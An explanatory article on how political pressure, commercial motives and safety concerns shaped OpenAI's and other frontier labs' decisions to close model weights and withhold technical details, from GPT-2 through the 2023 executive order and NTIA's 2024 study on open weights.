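# Political pressure on OpenAI and other frontier AI labs to close their models and withhold technical details

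## What labs can publish or withhold, and what counts as political pressure

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. When OpenAI started in 2015, AI researchers commonly published their models and methods, and for some years OpenAI did the same. Most leading labs have since stopped. They sell access to their best models over the internet, keep the models on computers they control, and disclose little about how they made them. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size.

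Governments have become more involved in these decisions. By December 2026 the US government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and exempted publicly downloadable American models from its review of new systems. But labs had their own reasons for secrecy before the government stepped in, since rivals can copy published work and strangers can misuse it. How much of the change in what labs release came from political pressure rather than these commercial and safety motives depends partly on what a lab opens or closes and on what counts as pressure.

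### Weights and the other parts of a model

The models these labs build are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The calculation combines the input, converted into numbers, with billions of other numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. The training program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned.

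This process costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts. Copying the result costs almost nothing, because a hundred billion weights stored at two bytes each make a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive.

Anyone with that file, a program to run it and enough hardware can use the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples to adapt its weights to a new purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, but someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

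Weights are only one of the things a lab can publish. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for describing how complete a release is, divides a model into a dozen or more parts and suggests a license for each, classing weights as data rather than code. Most disputes about openness concern six groups of these parts.

| Part | What it is | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Run the model and alter it |
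| Code | The programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it | Use downloaded weights, or repeat the training if the training code is included |
| Size, architecture and computing power | The number of weights, the layout of the calculation, and the amount of computation the training took | Estimate costs and build a similar network from scratch |
| Training data | The text, images and other examples | Look for private or copyrighted material, or train a rival model |
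| Training method | The sequence and settings of the training steps | Copy techniques that took the developer long trial and error |
| Test results | Scores on tests of ability and safety | Compare models and judge their dangers |

"Technical details" means the items in the middle of this table: a model's size, architecture, computing power, training data and training method. Test results are separate because labs that withhold all of these details usually still publish scores in a document called a model card.

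Closing a model and withholding its technical details are separate decisions, and labs have combined them in every way. Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models and the code to run them, but withholds the training code and data. Google DeepMind did the reverse with Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images. It described the design at length in a 2022 research paper but did not let outsiders use the model. BigScience, an international research project, published the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM. OpenAI withheld both the weights and the technical details of GPT-4.

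The difference between withholding weights and withholding methods helps in working out motives. An official who fears misuse by criminals should care most about weights, because criminals want a working model. One who fears foreign competitors has more reason to worry about methods, because they help a competent rival build both this model and its own next one. A lab protecting its commercial lead has reason to withhold both weights and methods.

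Even when a lab keeps a model's weights secret, others can copy part of the model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anyone who can query the closed model can collect its answers as training examples, and this costs far less than the original training. Weights can also be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. They doubted that AI data centers could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

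### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. "Open source" has a stricter meaning, though people often use the term for open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that the law or a contract forbids sharing, but must still describe it fully.

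Llama fails on two counts, since Meta withholds the training code and attaches conditions to the license. Those conditions may not bind anyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models had been put to Chinese military use, which the license expressly prohibited. For a government worried about misuse, whether the weights are public therefore usually matters far more than the license.

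### The steps of access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed "a false dichotomy", and most writers on the subject now describe a range of release levels. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a more detailed version of this scale with current examples.

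On the lowest step, only the developer's own staff can use the model. On the next, the developer also gives access to vetted partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with its Mythos model, which it made available to selected organizations but withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Such a release is a limited preview if the developer plans to sell the model generally later. The next step is a public service. The simplest kind is the developer's own website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney. Many developers also offer an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Some also let customers fine-tune the model through the service. The customer supplies the examples, and the developer trains the model on its own computers without releasing the weights. A model on any of these steps is closed.

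In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where others download a model's weights, because this limits what the developer can do. As long as the weights stay in-house, the developer can tighten the safety filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut down the whole service. After the download, it can do none of these things to the copies other people hold, and it cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. A determined person can still find the file elsewhere or keep a copy downloaded earlier.

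The government can order a lab to withdraw a closed model and expect the order to work, since the lab runs every copy. Officials who want to restrict an open-weight model have to act before its release, because the lab doesn't control the copies afterward. Officials who want more openness can still seek it later, since a lab that has withheld its weights can publish them next year, though waiting delays publication.

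In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps, to more people or in larger versions, and watches for harm before taking the next step. Solaiman treats staged access as one level of openness, but it can also be a way to move from more restricted levels to more open ones. The developer can stop or turn back at any point before the weights are public.

### Kinds of political pressure

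Political pressure here means any act by officials or legislators that increases or reduces the downsides of a release decision for a lab. These acts vary in strength.

The clearest form of political pressure is a legal order, which a lab must obey or fight in court. In the United States, the most important example is the export control, a rule that requires a government license before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons. A request from officials who could follow it with an order has less legal force, though it can be just as effective. The lab may refuse, but it has to guess the consequences.

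Legislators can criticize a lab in letters and hearings. This criticism isn't legally binding, but it can damage the lab's reputation and signals that legislation may follow. Governments can also offer incentives, since they buy AI services and can exempt a favored kind of release from a burdensome procedure.

The last kind is pressure that a lab merely expects, and an episode outside the release debate shows how it can work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies, but not companies, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) reports that Salesforce nonetheless renamed its AIForce platform SIForce, and that Elon Musk promised to turn SpaceXAI into SpaceXSI. Nobody had ordered either company to do this, but the pressure was not purely anticipated, because the White House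 had publicly attacked people who kept saying "AI". When a lab anticipates pressure over a model in this way, there may be no letter or order to find, so this kind of pressure is the hardest to prove, although it is also the easiest to allege.

Each of these forms of pressure can push labs toward openness or away from it. Laws can compel disclosure. California's SB 53, as Zhang notes, requires frontier developers to share how they govern and reduce risks, and the European Union's AI Act requires documentation. Officials can ask a lab to publish weights, and legislators can attack it for secrecy. An agency may prefer to buy models it can run on its own machines. A lab that expects officials to reward openness may publish weights before anyone asks.

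### The US bodies involved

Two of the bodies that deal with the labs are in the Department of Commerce, which oversees trade and technical standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's standards agency, NIST, tests AI models. In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on research and technology, and the Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates policy on computer security.

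NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives CAISI's new official name and lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The Department of Commerce has said that CAISI regularly coordinates with BIS, the bureau that can impose a license requirement, so a lab has reason to keep BIS in mind even in its voluntary dealings with CAISI.

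It has also become harder to tell on whose behalf CAISI acts. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said in October that three of the center's senior officials would now report to the heads of the two White House offices, whom the commerce secretary had about six months earlier invited to co-manage the center. In November, the move raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by then the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Authority inside the White House has also shifted. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes eight months in which Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, coordinated the departments' work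 on AI. In October 2026 the president gave a coordinating role to the director of national intelligence.

### Four tests of whether pressure caused a decision

If officials want a model closed and the lab then closes it, the officials did not necessarily cause the decision. Four tests help separate cause from coincidence, though none is conclusive on its own.

A decision attributed to political pressure should follow a documented government act. This test rules out many claims, but it can miss cases where a lab acted on pressure it only expected, since there may be no act to document. The lab's stated reason also matters. If the lab said at the time that it was responding to the government, that is some evidence of pressure, but weaker than it might seem. A lab may prefer to blame officials for a choice that also suits its business, or may play down their role to look independent.

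Comparing the lab with similar labs that were free of the pressure usually gives stronger evidence. If those labs decided differently, the pressure probably made a difference; if they all closed their models anyway, it probably did not. Similar labs are hard to find, though, because the government tends to press hardest on whichever lab has the most capable model. The remaining test is whether the lab changed course once the pressure ended. This works well for closed models but badly for open ones, because a lab cannot take back published weights.

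Suppose two fictional rival labs, Harrow and Tern, have about equally capable models. Harrow plans to publish the weights of its new model in May. In April the Commerce Department sends Harrow a letter asking it to hold them back while CAISI runs tests. A week later Harrow cites the letter and announces that it will sell the model as a service instead. Tern receives no letter and publishes its weights in June. The timing, Harrow's stated reason and the comparison with Tern all suggest that Harrow changed its plan because of the letter. In September the department withdraws its request, but Harrow still withholds the weights, and the service now brings in a third of its revenue. Harrow probably closed the model because of the letter and has kept it closed because of the revenue. If Harrow had stopped describing its training data two years before the letter arrived, the letter could not explain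 that decision.

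## From 2015 to 2023, OpenAI stops publishing its models and methods

OpenAI closed its models in steps. It delayed releasing the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, did not release those of GPT-3 in 2020, and withheld both the weights and the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023. It gave reasons each time. A lawsuit by one of its founders later made many of the founders' private emails public.

### The founding promise and its exceptions

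OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit research company co-chaired by Sam Altman, an investor, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code. It also promised to share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It said it could do this because it had no need to make money for anyone.

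OpenAI used looser wording in its certificate of incorporation, which it attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator. The certificate says the company "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but doesn't specify when that would be.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders discussed keeping some work closed before the launch. In June 2015 Altman told Musk they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

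Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court record wrote to Musk that publishing AI research could make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a short time. If a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such a capable system. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should share the benefits, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed five minutes later, answering "Yup".

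Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". In February 2016 OpenAI was offering new staff $175,000 a year plus a $125,000 bonus, while one researcher it wanted was earning $800,000 at Facebook. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a lab that let them publish could hire some of them for less. This reason for openness would matter less once OpenAI had money and a reputation.

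The founders disclosed part of the plan in March 2016, when a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording.

In April 2018 OpenAI made the expectation official in its charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter did not give competition as a reason to publish less.

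### What Musk v. OpenAI adds on motives

The founders' emails from the months before the charter often discuss competition. OpenAI had concluded in 2017 that it needed far more computing power than its donors could pay for. OpenAI (2024) later wrote that this would have taken billions of dollars a year, while the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

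Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had left to work for Musk at Tesla. On January 31, 2018, he emailed Musk that if OpenAI lacked the money to compete seriously with Google but kept doing its research in the open, it might be "helping them out 'for free'". Google could copy any advance almost immediately, he argued, and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

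OpenAI's leaders had heard a commercial argument for secrecy by the time they published a charter that mentioned only safety and security. This doesn't prove that the charter's stated reason was a cover. Sutskever had made the safety argument in private two years earlier. On the evening of Karpathy's email, Brockman wrote to Musk that he wanted OpenAI to keep other labs "honest and open via leading by example".

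In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, with a limit on their returns. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings and found that until 2021 it aimed to "help the world build safe AI technology". In that year's filing, the goal became for OpenAI to develop and deploy the technology itself. Helping others build AI requires telling them how, but OpenAI could pursue the new goal while keeping its methods secret.

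Musk left the board in 2018 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He claimed that he had given it about $38 million on the conditions that it stay a nonprofit and be open source. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence for these conditions unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

At the trial that spring, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of a promise to Musk to "open-source everything", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer argued OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the technology as the founding documents required.

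According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, OpenAI answered that it had publicly removed "open source" from its certificate and that it was not open source because it wanted to avoid accelerating competitors' progress. That reason is consistent with both commercial self-interest and a wish to protect everyone from a reckless race.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and the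 jury had substantial evidence for its finding, Fortune (2026) reported.

No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI had a duty to share its models or methods. The emails are better evidence of motives than the verdict is, although the two sides chose many of them to support their own cases.

### GPT-2, the staged release of 2019

OpenAI first held back a model for safety reasons ten months after the charter. The model was GPT-2, a language model that produced text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, which no earlier model had done so well.

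On February 14, 2019, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-2 but released only the smallest of the model's four versions. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the other three versions. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

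OpenAI then released the larger versions over nine months. It shared the two largest early with selected researchers, including a group at Cornell University that asked readers how credible they found the text the models generated.

| Number of weights | Public release | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | No score published with the final release |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
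| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, had also compared GPT-2's output with real journalism. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for articles from The New York Times. GPT-2's credibility score rose by only 0.19 points between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions, and OpenAI said this made it more willing to release the larger one. This argument relies on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Because the 774-million version was already public, releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

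OpenAI also tested whether software could recognize GPT-2's writing. A simple detector that counted words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time on the smallest version but only 74% on the largest. A detector that OpenAI built from another language model identified about 95% of the largest version's text, but OpenAI thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written and the detector misjudges 5% of articles of either kind. Among 10,000 articles, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so most of the articles it flags were written by people. A website could use such a detector to choose articles for a person to check, but not to delete articles automatically.

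By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his version, but decided against it after talking with OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy on August 22, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. They had trained their copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

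Withholding the full weights had thus delayed others by about six months. OpenAI's paper had described the method well enough for others to follow, and the computing cost no more than a new car. A lab that wanted a longer delay would have to withhold the method too or build a model that few others could afford.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no one doing so, though it acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had also shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. They tested this with four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

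The absence of misuse could mean that the delay had worked or that the model had never been very dangerous. The second seems more likely to me, because a public copy of the full model had existed for over two months without any visible wave of abuse. That is a short time, though, and covert misuse is hard to see.

OpenAI's one request to governments was to consider starting or expanding programs to monitor the spread and social effects of AI and to measure how fast its abilities were improving. These programs would give labs and governments better evidence for decisions about publication. OpenAI did not ask for a licensing system or a ban on releases. Irene Solaiman, who later devised the scale of release levels, led OpenAI's final report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

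Commercial motives explain little of this episode, although OpenAI created its investor-funded company less than a month after announcing GPT-2. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, and it released the full model publicly four months after Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July.

### GPT-3, a published method and a paid service

With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI published the method but withheld the weights, a much sharper separation than with GPT-2. Its May 2020 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the number of layers, the mix of training data and the amount of computation, and explained how the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024).

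OpenAI never released those weights. In June it began to offer GPT-3 through an API, at first to a limited group of customers, and gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Selling access would help pay for its research. The model was so large that few organizations could have run it, so a service would make it available to smaller companies. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused it.

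OpenAI had already made the last of these arguments about GPT-2, but it now listed money first. The point about size was partly true. At two bytes each, 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, far more memory than any single graphics chip had at the time. But universities and large companies could have run the model, and small businesses could have rented hardware, so size was a better reason to offer a service than to withhold the weights.

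In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3. Other customers could send requests through the API, but only Microsoft could work with the underlying model and build it into its own products. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite of open". Concern about misuse can justify giving the weights to one responsible company instead of the public, but it cannot easily justify exclusivity, which rules out other responsible companies and has mainly commercial value.

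Because OpenAI had described the method, others again built similar models, but more slowly. Leahy, the student who had held back his copy of GPT-2, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce GPT-3 and published smaller models along the way. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a model of the same size as GPT-3, and offered its weights to researchers who applied. That July, the international project released BLOOM, a slightly larger model that anyone could download. An open-weight model of GPT-3's size took about two years to appear, compared with six months for a public copy of GPT-2, mostly because the larger model cost so much more to train.

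OpenAI still published some of its models and methods in these years. In early 2022 it described in detail how it had used people's ratings of GPT-3's answers to train the model to follow instructions. That September it released the weights of Whisper, which turns speech into text. But when it launched ChatGPT in November, it published a short blog post and no research paper. ChatGPT became very popular, and by early 2023 OpenAI had a lead that competitors were eager to close.

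### GPT-4, the report without technical details

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, with the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report includes many test scores but cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as the reason for withholding details of the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the preparation of the data and the training method. OpenAI had disclosed most of these details for GPT-3 less than three years earlier.

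Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told journalists that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want its rivals to replicate the model quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, Fortune). He said safety would become a reason for secrecy as later models grew more capable of harm.

Sutskever said much the same to The Verge, as Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", although he expected that to change. Asked why OpenAI had abandoned its earlier approach, he replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to become extremely powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

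These statements are strong evidence of a commercial motive, because a company that wanted to look responsible would have given safety as its main reason. They only partly match the 2016 email, in which Sutskever predicted that danger would make OpenAI less open. By his own account, OpenAI closed GPT-4 mainly because of competition, before danger had become the main consideration.

Still, OpenAI saw safety and competition as partly linked. The report described "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would push other labs to hurry and lower their safety standards. OpenAI recruited forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would reduce this risk. OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety research and testing, and did not wait the extra six. It also published about 60 pages on the model's dangers and OpenAI's efforts to reduce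 them, which matches the charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less of its research in general but share more of its safety research.

Many researchers objected. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI argued that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose makers had never tested it in snow. Sasha Luccioni, a scientist at Hugging Face, said in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that she could not rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also complained that OpenAI had hidden the model's environmental impact and the hours of human labor behind it. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said it was misleading to call the document a technical report, and he feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's example.

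Other critics doubted the stated reasons. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said that anyone with enough resources could do what OpenAI had done and that the company was "just protecting their place in the market". Schmidt suspected that OpenAI was also hiding its training data to make itself harder to sue. Artists were suing Stability AI, which had trained its image generator on a public dataset where they could look up their own work.

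When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever said that training data was technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the model's size. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. The suspicion is plausible but unproven, and it would explain only the secrecy about data, because copyright owners gain nothing from knowing how many weights a model has.

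The secrecy also had defenders, though most had reservations. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to protect its business, but thought the secrecy set a bad precedent and left outsiders unable to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good, but she worried about the concentration of power and said individual companies should not be making such decisions. She wanted agreed rules and independent bodies to examine the risks of each model. Some people who feared a race toward dangerous AI were pleased, since a full account of what had worked and failed could have saved a wealthy competitor months.

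Sutskever conceded to the critics that if more people studied the models, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good". He said OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access for this purpose. But access to a model's answers doesn't reveal its training data, so this access did not resolve Schmidt's objection or make Luccioni's replication possible.

The safety argument for withholding technical details is also limited, because criminals have little use for them. In 2023, most organizations that could afford to train a similar model were OpenAI's commercial rivals, so secrecy could both slow a dangerous race and protect revenue. Outsiders had no way to tell how much each purpose mattered except by asking OpenAI.

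### Whether a government was behind any of these steps

No public document shows an official asking OpenAI to withhold GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-4, or their technical details. The most likely example of earlier government pressure dates from November 2018, three months before GPT-2, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published a notice asking the public which emerging technologies it should control. The bureau listed language processing as a possibility, but the notice imposed no duty on OpenAI, and OpenAI did not cite it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, testified at a congressional hearing on faked media in June 2019, four months after OpenAI began withholding GPT-2.

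The emails might have revealed a private request, at least in the early years. They run from May 2015 to March 2019, with almost nothing after that, so they are much better evidence about GPT-2 than about GPT-3 or GPT-4.

OpenAI never publicly cited pressure from officials as a reason for withholding its models and methods. Its stated reasons were misuse in 2019; revenue, access and misuse in 2020; and competition and safety in 2023. It could have deflected some of the anger over GPT-4 by saying that the government was worried, but Sutskever instead gave the less flattering explanation of competition.

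Labs working under the same governments made different choices about what to publish, and those choices followed their commercial positions more closely than anything a government had done. In October 2019 Google published the weights of T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, while OpenAI was still holding back a model one-seventh the size. Meta, which had no AI service of its own to protect, shared its replica of GPT-3 with researchers. In May 2023 Google, by then competing directly with ChatGPT, withheld the size of its PaLM 2 model.

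The remaining test, whether OpenAI changed course when pressure ended, is hard to apply because there was no known pressure. OpenAI did release the full GPT-2 model after first withholding it, once it had seen little sign of misuse and others had published a copy. It did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025.

The founders may still have expected political pressure. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". The email archives show that in July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in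 2018, and then become a "Government project", with two question marks in place of a date.

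## 2023 to January 2025, the first government moves on model weights

On February 24, 2023, while OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta described the training in a paper and offered the weights only to researchers and officials who applied. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), someone leaked the weights to the public on March 3, and Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down.

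### The senators' letter to Meta

On June 6 two senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. They wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread and seemed not to have assessed the risk properly (U.S. Senate, 2023). They gave Zuckerberg nine days to answer nine questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API instead, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to publish.

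The senators accepted much of the case for openness, writing that outsiders can find and fix faults in an open model and that closed development could leave AI to a few large companies. But they objected that Meta could no longer change LLaMA when people abused it. Their main example was a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA agreed to. This showed that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, though a scammer could easily write such a note without help. Their examples of actual use were also mild. People had automated their Tinder conversations, and Stanford researchers had taken down a LLaMA-based chatbot that gave false and troubling answers.

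Blumenthal and Hawley praised OpenAI by comparison for documenting the risks of ChatGPT and GPT-4 more fully. The report describing GPT-4's risks was the one researchers had criticized for its secrecy. Because the senators were asking about safety tests, a lab could reasonably conclude that closed weights and a long account of the dangers would satisfy Congress.

VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. The letter came three weeks after Sam Altman testified before the same subcommittee and agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but restated Meta's commitment to open science.

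On July 18, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 and let almost anyone download the weights. If the senators wanted Meta to be more cautious about publishing weights, they failed. Meta did describe its safety testing at much greater length, as they had wanted, but it had started training the model in January, so it may have planned the longer description before they wrote.

### The commitments and the executive order of 2023

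Three days after the Llama 2 release, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" against hackers and disloyal employees. They also agreed to give access to the weights only to staff who needed them for their work, and to publish reports on what their models could do and where they were unsafe.

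Meta could sign the commitments without changing its policy, because the promise about weights applied to those a company had not yet chosen to publish. The companies agreed only that any release should be intentional and come after they had considered security. The commitments also covered only future models more powerful than any then available, so they did not apply to Llama 2.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued a binding executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. The companies had to tell the department about the training, who held the weights, how they protected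 them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. They did not have to keep the weights secret or ask permission to publish them.

Biden deferred a decision on open models and, in section 4.6 of the order, told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by automating powerful cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which matters for open weights because users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning.

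Partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wrote to Biden that November with other investors and technologists. They argued that the definition was too broad and would burden small companies that published open models. The order's reporting rules lasted until President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### Why the Commerce Department chose to monitor open weights

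The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, carried out the study. In February 2024 it asked for comments (NTIA, 2024) and received 332. OpenAI wrote that both open weights and paid services had benefits, and that developers should assess the risks of very capable models before publishing their weights. Meta argued against restricting open release.

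NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA also thought a ban would deprive the government of some of the evidence it needed, because outside researchers could no longer study the models as closely.

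It said that restrictions might lead developers and investors to move to countries with looser rules, and that foreign labs could publish similar weights anyway. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software.

Any size limit would also go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion weights, was too small to meet Biden's definition but beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests. Many image models that people were already using to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, were smaller still, so a rule for large models would not have covered them.

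Waiting for evidence is risky because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA proposed watching closed models, which usually gained new abilities first. If a closed model could help someone make a weapon, the government would have some time before an open model could do the same. NTIA wanted the government to measure this interval, which it called the "policymaking runway", and to set danger thresholds in advance, with a possible response for each.

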